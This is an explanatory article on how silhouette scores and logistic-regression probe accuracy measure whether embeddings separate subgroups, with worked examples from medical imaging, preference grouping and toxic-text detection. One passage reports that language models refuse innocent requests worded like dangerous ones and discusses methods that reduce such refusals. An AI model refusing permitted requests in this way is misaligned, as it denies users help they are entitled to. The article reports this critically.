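# Silhouette score and logistic-regression probe accuracy as measures of whether embeddings separate subgroups

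## What it means for an embedding to separate subgroups

An embedding is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model uses to represent an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a person's viewing history. The encoder is the model, or the part of a model, that produces the embedding. Later steps of the computation often receive only the embedding, so people who build or audit these systems want to know what it contains. In particular, they want to know whether it separates subgroups, such as X-rays of women and men, users who like long answers and those who like short ones, or abusive and harmless messages.

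Researchers commonly use silhouette score or probe accuracy to measure whether an embedding separates subgroups. The silhouette score compares points' distance from their own group with their distance from the nearest other group. Probe accuracy is the share of new embeddings for which a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, predicts the group correctly. Researchers use the word "separate" for both, but the two can disagree sharply on the same data. Much of this disagreement is only apparent, because the two measure different things.

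### Embeddings, distances and groups

An embedding of *d* numbers is a point in a space with *d* dimensions. Google's beginner lesson *Embeddings* illustrates this with food. One axis measures how much a dish resembles a sandwich, and the other how much it resembles a dessert. Apple strudel could be at (0.5, 0.3) and a hot dog at (0.2, −0.5). The straight-line distance between them is the square root of 0.3² + 0.8², or about 0.85, and a smaller distance means that the model represents two items as more alike. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, and a single dimension rarely has a meaning as clear as resemblance to a dessert. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) runs image encoders on chest X-rays, including one that produces 512 numbers per image and two that produce 768.

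Training determines which items an encoder places close together. In Google's example, cereal and breakfast sausage are probably close together for a model that suggests dishes by time of day, and far apart for a model that separates vegetarian food from the rest. The claim that "the embeddings separate vegetarian dishes" is therefore mostly about one encoder and its inputs, not about food in general.

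To measure how well embeddings separate subgroups, researchers usually freeze the encoder, which means leaving its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. If the encoder kept learning during the measurement, the score would describe a different encoder from the one under study. They then run every input through the frozen encoder and store the resulting vectors. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with nine image models, taking each vector from the model's final layer.

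A subgroup is a set of inputs or people that share a known label, such as sex, hospital or preference type. The label comes from outside the embedding, such as from a hospital record, a questionnaire, an annotator or sometimes another model. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used a separate classifier to score each text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and labelled texts scoring 0.5 or higher as toxic. Any measure of separation computed with such labels depends on the classifier's mistakes and the chosen threshold.

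The simplest summary of a subgroup's position is its centroid, the average of its vectors in each dimension. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, computed centroids for patients of different sex, race and age and compared them one dimension at a time. A centroid does not show how widely the vectors spread around it. Two groups whose centroids are 1 unit apart are clearly separated if every member lies within 0.1 units of its group's centroid, but thoroughly mixed if the members are scattered 10 units in all directions.

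A cluster is, loosely, a group of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest. There is no agreed strict definition, and Hennig (2015) argues in *What are the true clusters?* that there can't be one, because people cluster data for different purposes and want different things from the result. Subgroups are defined by labels, not by where the points lie, so a subgroup may not form a cluster. In Hennig's example of an attitude survey, male and female are meaningful categories, but men and women may answer in much the same way, and then their answers won't form separate male and female clusters.

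### Four questions in one word

Two papers on toxic text measure separation in different ways. Both use a language model's activations, the intermediate vectors it computes as it reads or writes, as embeddings. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) fits a linear classifier to the activations of each attention head (one of many small parallel units inside the model) and uses the classifier's accuracy on unseen texts to measure how well that head separates toxic from non-toxic text. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tests how well activations separate truly toxic prompts from prompts that merely look toxic. It runs k-means, an algorithm that sorts points around a chosen number of centroids without seeing any labels, then pairs the clusters with the labels in the most favourable way and counts the matches. Both measures are sensible, but the same vectors could score well on one and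 badly on the other.

K-means is relevant to *clustering*, that is, whether the points fall into clusters when the labels are ignored. Zhang, Zhong and Yuan (2019), in *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms*, warn against expecting the clusters to follow the labels. In their example, a table of heights and weights, each person's sex is a valid label, but the points form something close to a single cloud, so an algorithm that returns one cluster is not wrong. Members of one class can also form two dense patches with empty space between them, which gives the data more clusters than classes. A silhouette score helps answer the clustering question only if the groups come from a clustering algorithm, in which case it measures the quality of the algorithm's grouping. To compare that grouping with the known labels, researchers often use the adjusted Rand index, a chance-corrected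 measure of agreement between two groupings.

Someone who already has the labels can skip the clustering algorithm and measure *compactness*, which is whether the known groups occupy tight regions that lie far from one another. A label-based silhouette, meaning a silhouette score whose groups are the known labels, combines both properties in a single number. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) describes the average silhouette width, another name for the score, as a compromise between how homogeneous the clusters are and how well separated they are from each other. Loose groups far apart can therefore get the same score as tight groups close together. Embeddings with a poor label-based score may still have clear clusters. For example, if the labels are sex, the embeddings may cluster by X-ray machine, with equal numbers of men and women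 in each cluster.

Another sense of separation is *decodability*, which means that a classifier can predict the group from the vector better than chance. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on frozen embeddings and scored on embeddings it has not seen. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, use this sense when they define "subgroup separability" as "the ease with which individuals can be identified as subgroup members". A logistic-regression probe draws a flat boundary through the space, a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. If some flat boundary divides two groups without error, the groups are linearly separable. That is a much stronger condition than decodability, so papers that call groups "linearly separable" because a probe beats chance overstate what they found. The probe's score is not calculated from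 distances between points. A probe can therefore do very well by putting nearly all its weight on one direction out of 768, even when the other 767 dominate the distances and contain no information about the group.

Researchers have often taken high probe performance to show more than decodability. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, lists three things that people take it to indicate: that the representation is of good quality with respect to the property, that the information is readable, or that it is extractable. The last two are close to decodability, but the first is a stronger claim.

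Clustering, compactness and decodability do not show whether a model uses group membership to make its predictions. For example, a hospital might train a pneumonia classifier on embeddings from which a probe can predict sex. The classifier has its own weights, so its predictions may not depend on any direction in which the sexes differ. A second classifier, trained on the same embeddings with different data, may depend heavily on those directions. Use therefore depends on the classifier as well as the embedding, and no score computed only from embeddings and group labels can measure it.

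Researchers have to change the group information and see what happens to the output. Kim, Kim and colleagues did a version of this by subtracting from each embedding the part that a linear regression could predict from a patient attribute, retraining the classifier that detects findings such as pneumonia, and recording how much its performance fell. They call the result an association because removing an attribute also removes the image features that go along with it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a long catalogue of information present inside models. They stress that researchers still need to think hard about what they can conclude from the presence of information alone.

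### Three pictures

The differences are easiest to see in two dimensions, with invented data and groups of equal size.

Embeddings can form two distant clumps, for example with all the women's within 1 unit of the point (0, 0) and all the men's within 1 unit of (10, 0). Any two women's embeddings are then at most 2 units apart, and any woman's is at least 8 units from any man's. A clustering algorithm finds the clumps without the labels. The silhouette score is high because the groups are compact and far apart, and the probe accuracy is high because a vertical line at 5 divides them without error. These scores don't show whether a later classifier uses the separation, since it might use only the vertical coordinate, which has nothing to do with sex.

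**Two overlapping clouds, shifted along one direction.** Each group now forms a round, normally distributed cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the men's cloud is centred 1.5 units to the right of the women's. Heights and weights look roughly like this. Plotted in a single colour, the points form one hump, with no gap or dip to suggest two groups. Many women have a man as their nearest neighbour, and the label-based silhouette is low. Yet a vertical line halfway between the centroids puts about 77% of people on the correct side, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so sex is clearly decodable even though the groups don't form clusters or compact regions.

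Suppose one hospital takes all its scans on a single machine, and their embeddings form a tight group within 1 unit of the origin. Scans from many other hospitals form a broad group, spread evenly over a disc of radius 10 around the same origin. Every point in the broad group is closer, on average, to the tight group than to the rest of its own group. The mean silhouette score therefore combines high scores from the tight group with negative scores from the broad one. Because the groups share a centroid and each spreads equally in all directions, no direction helps a logistic regression tell them apart, and its accuracy stays close to chance. A classifier with a circular boundary would be almost perfect, since only 1 in 100 of the broad group's points lies within 1 unit of the origin. A clustering algorithm that looks for dense patches can also find the tight group, but k-means with two clusters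 cuts the disc along a straight line and misses it.

### Who asks, and what a wrong answer costs

The question is most pressing in medical imaging, because auditors worry that a diagnostic model treats patients differently by sex, age or race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a typical set-up. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the second-to-last layer of a frozen chest X-ray model to predict these attributes, and had three experienced radiologists guess the same attributes from the images.

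Jones and Glocker explain why the answer matters with a line of probability theory. Write *x* for the image, *y* for the diagnosis and *a* for the subgroup. Then

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

The probability of a diagnosis given the image is a weighted average of the group-specific probabilities, where the weights are the probabilities that the patient belongs to each group, given the image. Suppose the training data wrongly record some sick women as healthy. If the image reveals the patient's sex, the weight on the true group is close to 1, and a model can learn one rule for men and a worse one for women. If the image reveals nothing about sex, the weights stay at the groups' overall shares, and the model has to use the same weights for everyone, so the correctly labelled men dilute the error.

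An auditor who sees one undivided cloud in a plot and reports that the embeddings "do not separate" the sexes could miss this danger entirely. The opposite mistake is to assume that a model uses an attribute because it can be decoded from the embeddings, and then to remove it, which may reduce accuracy without helping any patient. Askari and Golnari also raise the issue of privacy. People often assume that an embedding that encodes who a patient is will also make it easier to find out whether that patient's record was in the training data. If so, one remedy could serve both fairness and privacy, but otherwise each needs its own audit.

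In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) divide users into a small number of preference groups, which share a frozen encoder but each have their own reward model (a model that predicts what people in the group will like). This is a compromise for devices such as powered exoskeletons, where one policy for everybody tends to neglect minority preferences, and one policy per user means too little data for each and too many policies for the maker to validate. They rated the groups with a silhouette score computed from the distances between users' true preference weights, which they knew because the users were simulated. A high score therefore shows that the method grouped users with similar preferences together, but not that the encoder's embeddings separate those groups.

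*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) represents each user mainly by the average embedding of the responses that user preferred, and compares silhouette scores to choose how many groups to form. Using too few groups averages away a minority's preferences, while using too many leaves each reward model with data from only a handful of people.

With harmful text, mistakes about separation affect users directly. Language models sometimes refuse innocent requests, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, because they are worded like dangerous ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* discusses two methods for reducing these refusals, SCANS and Surgical, whose success depends largely on how separable the innocent and toxic prompts are in the model's activations. A developer who wrongly believes the prompts are separable ships a model that keeps refusing innocent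 questions or starts answering dangerous ones. If k-means clusters match the labels poorly, a developer might also conclude that the activations hold no usable distinction and discard a detector that would have worked, since a classifier trained on the labels can succeed where k-means fails.

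## Computing the silhouette score from subgroup labels

A silhouette score requires only a group label for each point and a distance between every pair of points. Rousseeuw (1987) proposed the measure in *Silhouettes* as a way to plot the output of a clustering algorithm. The plot had one row of asterisks per point, with longer rows for points that fitted their clusters better. The average over all points, which people now report on its own, summarized that plot.

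### The definition

For a point *i* in group A, the calculation has four steps.

1. Average the distances from *i* to the other members of A. This is a(i). The point itself doesn't count, so the divisor is the size of the group minus one.
2. For each other group, average the distances from *i* to all its members. The smallest of these averages is b(i), and the group that produces it is the point's neighbour.
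3. Compute the silhouette value, s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)).
4. Average s(i) over all points to get the silhouette score.

When a(i) is smaller than b(i), the formula reduces to 1 − a(i)/b(i). A value of 0.5 means the neighbouring group is, on average, twice as far away as the point's own group. A value of 0 means the two are equally far, and a negative value means the other group is closer. s(i) always lies between −1 and 1. If a point is alone in its group, a(i) is undefined, and Rousseeuw sets s(i) to zero, a choice he calls arbitrary but neutral.

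With two subgroups, step 2 has only one candidate. With three or more, the score uses only each point's nearest other subgroup, so two overlapping subgroups can lower the score no matter how far away the others are.

Six points on a line can illustrate the formula. Group A is at 0, 1 and 2, and group B is at 5, 6 and 7.

| Point | Group | a(i) | b(i) | s(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1.5 | 6 | 0.75 |
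| 1 | A | 1 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | A | 1.5 | 4 | 0.625 |
| 5 | B | 1.5 | 4 | 0.625 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 7 | B | 1.5 | 6 | 0.75 |

The point at 0, for example, is 1 and 2 away from the other points in its group, an average of 1.5, and 5, 6 and 7 away from the points in the other group, an average of 6. Its silhouette value is (6 − 1.5)/6 = 0.75. The mean over all six points is 0.725.

If the point at 2 is relabelled B, its average distance is 4 to its own group and 1.5 to the other, so its value becomes (1.5 − 4)/4 = −0.625. With two groups, relabelling a point always flips the sign of its value. The other five values also change, because both groups have changed. The score falls from 0.725 to 0.45, which shows how much one wrong label can lower it in a small sample.

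One of Rousseeuw's two conditions for using the method is that the distances are on a ratio scale. *Cluster Analysis to Understand Socio-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Walther and Lüdeke, 2012) defines this as a scale with a unit and an absolute zero, so that the ratio of two numbers has a meaning. Multiplying every distance by 10 leaves all silhouette values unchanged, but adding 10 to every distance lowers the value of the point at 0 from 0.75 to 0.28. Straight-line distances between embeddings meet this condition.

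His other condition is that the user is looking for compact, clearly separated clusters. The formula uses average distances, which work best when groups are roughly spherical. Members of a long, thin group are far from one another on average, so a(i) is large even if the group is surrounded by empty space.

### What Rousseeuw used it for

Clustering algorithms such as k-means return as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not the data contain any. Rousseeuw wanted a way to judge the result and, in particular, to choose the number of clusters. He argued heuristically that the average silhouette value should peak near the natural number of clusters, because requesting too few or too many lowers the silhouette values. If the user requests too few, the algorithm has to merge natural groups, which makes a(i) large. If the user requests too many, it has to split a natural group, which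 makes b(i) small because the other part of the group is nearby. *Clustering with the Average Silhouette Width* (Batool and Hennig, 2019) describes the score as a popular index for estimating the number of clusters.

In his main example, students in a political science class in Belgium rated how different twelve countries were from one another on a scale from 1 to 9, and Rousseeuw averaged their ratings. (A scale that starts at 1 has no absolute zero, so it doesn't quite meet his own condition. On a scale from 0 to 8, the same opinions would have given silhouette values further from zero.) An algorithm similar to k-means divided the countries into two clusters, one with the Western and most of the developing countries, the other with four Communist countries and India. The score was 0.28. With three clusters, where Brazil, India and Zaire formed the third, it rose to 0.33, the highest for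 any number of clusters from two to twelve.

Individual silhouette values can identify points that fit neither cluster well, which the overall average does not show. In the two-cluster solution, where the overall average was 0.28, India's average dissimilarity was 5.96 to the Communist countries in its own cluster and 5.69 to the seven countries in the other, which gives a value of −0.04. Rousseeuw interpreted India as an intermediate case, far from both clusters.

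Rousseeuw also gave an example of a misleading average. Seven points coincide and an eighth lies far away. A clustering algorithm set to find two clusters puts the outlier in one and the other seven points in the other. The seven points each get a value of 1, the outlier gets 0 by convention, and the average is 7/8, or about 0.88. With 1,000 points and one outlier, it would be 0.999. He warned readers never to accept a high average "at its face value" and told them to check the plot for its cause. For subgroups, the equivalent is to plot the silhouette values separately for each label.

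Rousseeuw's method of choosing the number of clusters compares groupings of one dataset with one set of distances. He also judged single results, taking the narrow silhouettes of the two country clusters as a sign of relatively weak structure and a very high average, outliers aside, as a sign of very strong structure. But he did not argue that a score of 0.33 on the countries could be compared with 0.33 on something else, and comparing encoders by silhouette score requires that kind of comparison.

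### Choices that change the number

The original silhouette formula accepts any grouping, whether or not an algorithm produced it. Trauwaert, Rousseeuw and Kaufman later extended the plots in *Some Silhouette-Based Graphics for Clustering Interpretation*. A researcher can group points by sex or hospital to compute a label-based silhouette, but the result means something different from a score for k-means clusters. K-means looks for compact groups, so its clusters score well almost by design. If points are spread evenly along a line, with no real groups, k-means with two clusters cuts the line in the middle and scores about 0.63, while labels assigned by coin toss score about 0. Readers can therefore learn very little from a reported silhouette of 0.6 unless they know where the groups came from.

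Negative values also need a different reading for subgroup labels. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *silhouette_score*, a Python function for computing the score, a negative value generally indicates a point in the wrong cluster. That makes sense if an algorithm chose the cluster. If the label is the patient's recorded sex, a negative value for a woman means only that her embedding is closer, on average, to the men's embeddings than to the other women's, not that her record is wrong.

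**Distance.** The Python function uses Euclidean (straight-line) distance by default. A common alternative for embeddings is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It ignores the vectors' lengths, so it discards any group information they carry. For example, if the six points lie on a single ray from the origin, at distances 1, 2, 3 for one group and 6, 7, 8 for the other, the Euclidean score is still 0.725, but the cosine score is 0 because every pair has a cosine distance of 0.

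Euclidean and cosine distance also give different silhouette scores when all vectors have length 1, even though they then rank pairs identically. For such vectors, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance. If a point is at Euclidean distance 0.5 from every member of its own group and 1 from every member of the other, its silhouette value is 0.5. The corresponding cosine distances are 0.125 and 0.5, which give a silhouette value of 0.75. The sensible choice is usually the distance that the later system uses, such as cosine distance for a search engine that ranks items by cosine similarity.

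**Scaling.** A coordinate with a wide range dominates Euclidean distances, even if it is unrelated to the groups. If the six points are given a second coordinate that alternates between 0 and 20, they become (0, 0), (1, 20), (2, 0), (5, 20), (6, 0) and (7, 20). The groups are as far apart on the first coordinate as before, but the score falls from 0.725 to 0.03. Rescaling both coordinates to run from 0 to 1 raises it only to 0.22, because the irrelevant coordinate still contributes to every distance. Janssen and colleagues cite a warning from the clustering literature that even one or two irrelevant variables can seriously interfere with finding the clusters, and an embedding may have hundreds of them.

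Rescaling isn't always an improvement. It gives every coordinate the same influence, including those that barely vary and may be mostly noise. The score then measures how well the groups separate under the adjusted distances rather than the encoder's own. Trying several scalings and reporting the highest score biases the result toward separation.

The silhouette score depends on whether each vector represents an observation or a person. Suppose the six points are people, and each contributes two observations, one 3 below their average and one 3 above. Averaging each person's observations gives the original values of 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 and the score of 0.725. Scoring the twelve observations separately gives 0.13, because observations from the two groups now overlap. The score of 0.725 is relevant if a system will have a person's full history, and the score of 0.13 is relevant if it has to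 act on a single message or scan. Scoring observations separately also gives more weight to people who contribute more of them, and repeated scans of one patient can make a group look tighter than it would with new patients.

*Evaluating Learner Representations for Differentiation Prior to Instructional Outcomes* (Park, Medhat and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that online students in a graduate computer science course asked an AI teaching assistant. It reports a silhouette score of 0.028 for "question-level" representations and 0.507 for "learner-level" ones. The higher learner-level score may not mean that combining questions brings out differences between students that single questions blur, although it is easy to read it that way.

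Both scores use one vector per student, for the same 39 students. The question-level vector is the average of the 384-number embeddings of a student's questions. The learner-level vector has 45 numbers, which summarise estimated instructional needs, the timing of questions, the text of recommendations and some features of the question embeddings. Park and colleagues rescaled each of those 45 numbers to a common range, a step they don't describe for the question embeddings. The two representations therefore differ in features, number of dimensions and apparently scaling, any of which could account for much of the gap. Park and colleagues also formed the groups by running k-means separately on each representation. The score of 0.507 shows that k-means found fairly compact groups among 39 summary vectors, but not that any known kind of student is separate from any other. Park and colleagues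 note that the silhouette depends on the clustering, and that large separation between learners may reflect noise.

The number of pairwise distances grows with the square of the number of points. Sträng and Dinh (2025), in *An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering*, calculate that a table of distances for 100,000 points has 10 billion entries and takes up 40 GB of memory at 4 bytes each. Researchers therefore often compute the score on a random subset, and scikit-learn has an option for this.

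A uniform random subset can leave very few members of a small subgroup. In *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation*, Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas (2024) simulated four groups of 100 points, then added 5,000 points to one of them. A uniform sample of 100 from the enlarged data contains about two points from each small group, and the score fluctuated from sample to sample. They propose drawing the same number of points from every group, which removed most of the fluctuation. But the ordinary average over such a sample gives every group equal weight, so it estimates a different quantity from the score on the full data. Researchers should repeat whichever sampling method they use with several random seeds and report the spread.

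At the end of his paper, Rousseeuw mentioned a faster variant that uses the distance from each point to a group's centre instead of the average distance to all the group's members. With 100,000 points and two groups, this requires 200,000 distances instead of billions. The centre can be the centroid or the medoid, which is the group member with the smallest total distance to the others.

This version usually gives higher scores. In the six-point example, the centroids are at 1 and 6. The point at 1 is at distance 0 from its own centroid, so it gets a value of 1, and the overall score is 0.86, compared with 0.725 from the full calculation. Papers and software do not always make clear which version they used. CRAN's *Silhouette Package*, an add-on for the statistics language R, includes an example that computes distances to k-means centroids for a well-known set of iris measurements. The output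 labels the result, 0.6664, a "medoid silhouette", and it is not directly comparable with an ordinary silhouette score.

### Where 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7 come from

Many papers use cut-offs of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.25 to interpret silhouette scores. These come from a table in *Finding Groups in Data*, a 1990 textbook by Leonard Kaufman and Rousseeuw, and do not appear in the 1987 paper. A University of Alberta tutorial reproduces the table. Under the heading "Proposed Interpretation", it lists scores of 0.71 and above as a strong structure, 0.51 to 0.70 as a reasonable one, 0.26 to 0.50 as a weak one that "could be artificial", and 0.25 or below as no substantial structure found.

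The bands are a rule of thumb. The formula gives no reason to draw a boundary at 0.5 rather than 0.4, and the boundary has no associated error rate. They were also meant for the highest average obtained after trying different numbers of clusters. *Question about PAM clustering method*, a 2003 post to R's mailing list, quotes the rule as applying when "even that highest width is below (say) 0.25". Later uses of the rule tend to omit both "highest" and "(say)".

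*Cluster Analysis of Educational Data* (2015), for instance, says "it has been shown" that scores below 0.50 rule out reasonable cluster structures. *On the discovery of social roles in large scale social systems* (2015) applies the bands to the centroid version and calls its clusterings, which score 0.73 and 0.90, excellent. In the six-point example, the original score was 0.725 and the centroid score was 0.86, so data with a centroid score of 0.73 could easily score below 0.7 on the original measure.

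The bands only partly fit Rousseeuw's own examples. The 0.28 for two clusters of countries falls in the weak band, which agrees with his reading at the time. But another of his datasets has four visible groups of points in two dimensions. The correct four clusters scored 0.74, and two clusters, which wrongly merge the groups in pairs, still scored 0.58, in the "reasonable" band.

Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2020), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, tested the 0.5 cut-off on simulated datasets, each with 1,000 observations of 15 features drawn from two known groups of equal size. Without preprocessing, none of the datasets reached 0.5, even when the groups differed by 2.1 standard deviations on every feature. Many did reach it after UMAP, a method that reduces data to a few dimensions and is designed to keep neighbouring points close together. Whether data count as clustered could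 therefore depend on whether the researcher computes the score on the original vectors or on a two-dimensional projection of them.

In simpler data with two features, Dalmaijer and colleagues put the centres of two equal groups 3 units apart. K-means assigned most observations to the right group, but with 160 observations only 22% of the simulated datasets reached a silhouette score of 0.5. At 4 units, all of them did. For data of this kind, a score below 0.5 is therefore poor evidence that groups are absent. The cut-off did avoid false positives when the data came from a single normally distributed cloud, where k-means never reached 0.5 in 100 simulations. It doesn't avoid them for every shape of data, since the evenly filled line scored about 0.63 with no groups in it.

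Another problem with fixed bands is that most datasets can't reach 1 under any grouping. Sträng and Dinh show how to calculate a ceiling that no grouping can exceed. For each point, they sort its distances to all the others, then put the nearest points in its group and the rest in a second group. They try every possible group size, keep the highest silhouette value, and average these values over all points. For the six points the ceiling is 0.77, so 0.725 is close to the best possible score.

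In one simulation, with 400 points in 64 dimensions, an algorithm recovered the five true groups without error. The silhouette score was 0.249, which falls in the 1990 table's range for no substantial structure, but the upper bound for this dataset was 0.376. Much of the apparent weakness came from the data's geometry, because distances within groups were fairly similar to distances between groups.

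The ceiling is less helpful when it is high. For a dataset of wholesale customers, Sträng and Dinh found a score of 0.400 and a ceiling of 0.951, and they can't tell whether a much better grouping exists or the ceiling is just too high. The ceiling also isn't a target for known labels, such as patients' sex, because they weren't chosen to maximise the silhouette score. A label-based score of 0.05 may be far below the ceiling and still reflect a real difference between the groups. The 1990 bands are even less useful for known labels because they apply only after someone has searched for the best grouping.

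## Training and scoring a logistic-regression probe

A silhouette score follows directly from the subgroup labels and the distances between embeddings. A probe is trained on part of the data and scored on the rest, so its accuracy depends on how it was trained as well as on the embeddings.

### The model

For two groups, A and B, logistic regression converts an embedding *x* into a probability that it belongs to B:

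p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the embedding, and *b* is a single number, the bias. The product w · x is the sum of the embedding's numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The sum w · x + b can take any value, and the formula converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 3 gives 0.95 and −3 gives 0.05.

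The probe predicts B when p is above 0.5, which happens when w · x + b is positive. The boundary is the set of points where this sum is 0. It is flat because the same step changes the sum by the same amount wherever it starts. The direction of w determines which way the boundary faces, and the length of w determines how abruptly the probability changes across it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a probe learns its direction from labelled examples, while some other methods fix a direction in advance and add only a threshold.

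Training means finding the *w* and *b* with the lowest log loss. For one example, the log loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the probe gave to the correct group. A q of 0.95 costs 0.05, a q of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a q of 0.01 costs 4.6. Most software adds a penalty on the size of *w*. In scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a widely used Python implementation, the default quantity to minimise is

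average log loss + (α / 2n) · ‖w‖²

where n is the number of training examples, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. The bias carries no penalty.

With three or more groups, each group *k* gets its own weights w_k and bias b_k, and the softmax function gives the probability of group *k* as exp(w_k · x + b_k) divided by the sum of the same expression over all groups. The boundary between any two groups is still flat. If a third group, C, joins the earlier example at 10, 11 and 12, a softmax probe can place one boundary at 3.5 and another at 8.5. A separate yes-or-no probe for group B would fail on this line, because no single threshold has B on one side and both other groups on the other. Ordered subgroups such as age bands can have this layout.

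### Six points on a line

In the silhouette example, group A is at 0, 1 and 2, and group B is at 5, 6 and 7. With w = 2 and b = −7, the boundary is at 3.5. The point at 2 has a sum of 2 × 2 − 7 = −3, so its predicted probability of belonging to group B is 1 / (1 + e³), or 0.047. The probability is 0.001 for the point at 0 and 0.953 for the point at 5. All six predictions are correct, and the average log loss is 0.019.

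Doubling both numbers, to *w* = 4 and *b* = −14, leaves the boundary at 3.5 but lowers the probability at 2 to 0.002 and the log loss to 0.0008. Each further doubling lowers the loss again. Whenever a flat boundary separates the training data without error, the loss has no minimum at any finite *w*, and the weights grow until the software stops. The *w* it returns then depends more on the stopping rule than on the data.

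A probe trained on embeddings can normally separate its training data perfectly. A flat boundary in 768 dimensions can divide 769 points into any two groups, unless the points happen to be specially aligned. A probe trained on such embeddings from 500 patients should therefore reach perfect accuracy on its training data even if the labels are random.

The penalty gives the loss a minimum. At scikit-learn's default strength, fitting the six points gives w ≈ 1.04 and a probability of 0.17 for the point at 2. With a penalty 100 times weaker, w rises to about 3.1 and the probability falls to 0.01. The boundary stays at 3.5, so the accuracy is 100% in both cases.

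Moving group B closer, to 2.2, 3.2 and 4.2, doesn't change the accuracy either. The gap shrinks from 3 units to 0.2, but a boundary at 2.1 still divides the groups without error. Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each point is on, not how far away it is. With the default penalty, however, the point at 2 now gets a probability of 0.47, and the log loss rises from 0.10 to 0.34. The silhouette score also changes, falling from 0.725 to 0.29.

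### Choosing the layer and the vector

The first step is to extract the embeddings, which can come from many different layers of a deep network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the word "probe" for these classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a model. They trained a linear classifier on each layer's output, without letting it affect the network, and measured how well it predicted the network's own target classes. *Probing Classifiers* traces the idea to two 2015 papers that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings.

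In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 target classes, Alain and Bengio found a probe error of 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Each layer computes its output from the previous one, so deeper layers can't add information about the image. Alain and Bengio explain that they instead rearrange the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Low probe accuracy at an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing there.

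Kapil and Upla (*TGO-III*, 2026) found a similar pattern in a vision transformer, a newer type of image model. Accuracy rose faster after about the tenth of its twelve blocks and was highest at the final output. But both results concern classes that the model was trained to tell apart. A model trained to detect pneumonia is not directly trained to separate men from women, so sex may be easier to decode from a middle layer than from the last one. An auditor should usually probe the layer whose output the later system receives. An auditor who tries every layer should choose one using validation data, because the best of twelve test scores is biased upward.

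Many layers produce a separate vector for each image patch or word, which the researcher has to reduce to one. Researchers commonly average the vectors or use the vector of a special summary position, the CLS token. Alain and Bengio pooled each of ResNet-50's channels over the image, which reduced one layer's output from about 200,000 numbers (28 × 28 × 256) to 256. They did this to save storage and because a probe with too many inputs can memorise its training data.

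Some studies let the classifier learn how to combine the vectors. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, predicted sex, age and race from microscope slides of tissue. Their classifier learned from the demographic labels which of up to 100,000 small image tiles per case to attend to. Its AUC (explained below) for sex averaged 0.828 across organs. This is evidence that sex can be decoded from the vectors, but a logistic regression on averaged tile vectors is much less flexible and might well score lower.

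### Splitting, scaling and choosing the penalty

The researcher next divides the data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for making choices such as the strength of the penalty, and a test set for the final score. The split has to come before any other processing that learns from the data. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls* shows what happens otherwise, with 200 examples, 10,000 random features and random labels. Picking the 25 features most related to the labels in the full data, then splitting, gave a test accuracy of 76%. Picking them from the training set alone gave 50%, which is the right answer for labels that nothing can predict. (The classifier was not a logistic regression, but the leak came from the choice of features.)

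After splitting the data, the researcher standardises each embedding coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both statistics should come from the training set, and the researcher uses the same values to standardise the validation and test sets. Computing them from the whole dataset is a milder leak than the one above, because it doesn't use the labels, but it is just as easy to avoid.

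The penalty makes a probe sensitive to the scale of its inputs. Recording the six points in units 100 times larger changes them to 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07. The probe then needs w = 200 to give the probabilities that w = 2 gave before, which makes the penalty 10,000 times as large. At the default penalty strength, the fitted probe gives all six points a probability of almost exactly 0.5. In an embedding with hundreds of coordinates, the penalty would make the probe largely ignore a coordinate like this one and rely on coordinates with wider ranges.

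To choose the penalty's strength, the researcher trains one probe at each of several strengths, often spaced by factors of 10, and keeps the one that does best on the validation set. Reports of the chosen value can confuse readers because software has traditionally used C, the *inverse* of the penalty's strength. A value of 0.01 means a strong penalty if it refers to C, but a weak one if it refers to α, which increases with the strength. scikit-learn is switching from C to α in version 1.10, so papers will use both for some time.

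Fixing the penalty in advance is also defensible. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026), which compares encoders for satellite images, uses C = 1 throughout, with features standardised on the training split. This prevents tuning from favouring one encoder, although C = 1 may suit some embeddings better than others. The effect of a fixed C also depends on sample size. Because scikit-learn divides the penalty by the number of training examples, the penalty has 100 times as much weight relative to the average loss with 1% of the training data as with all of it.

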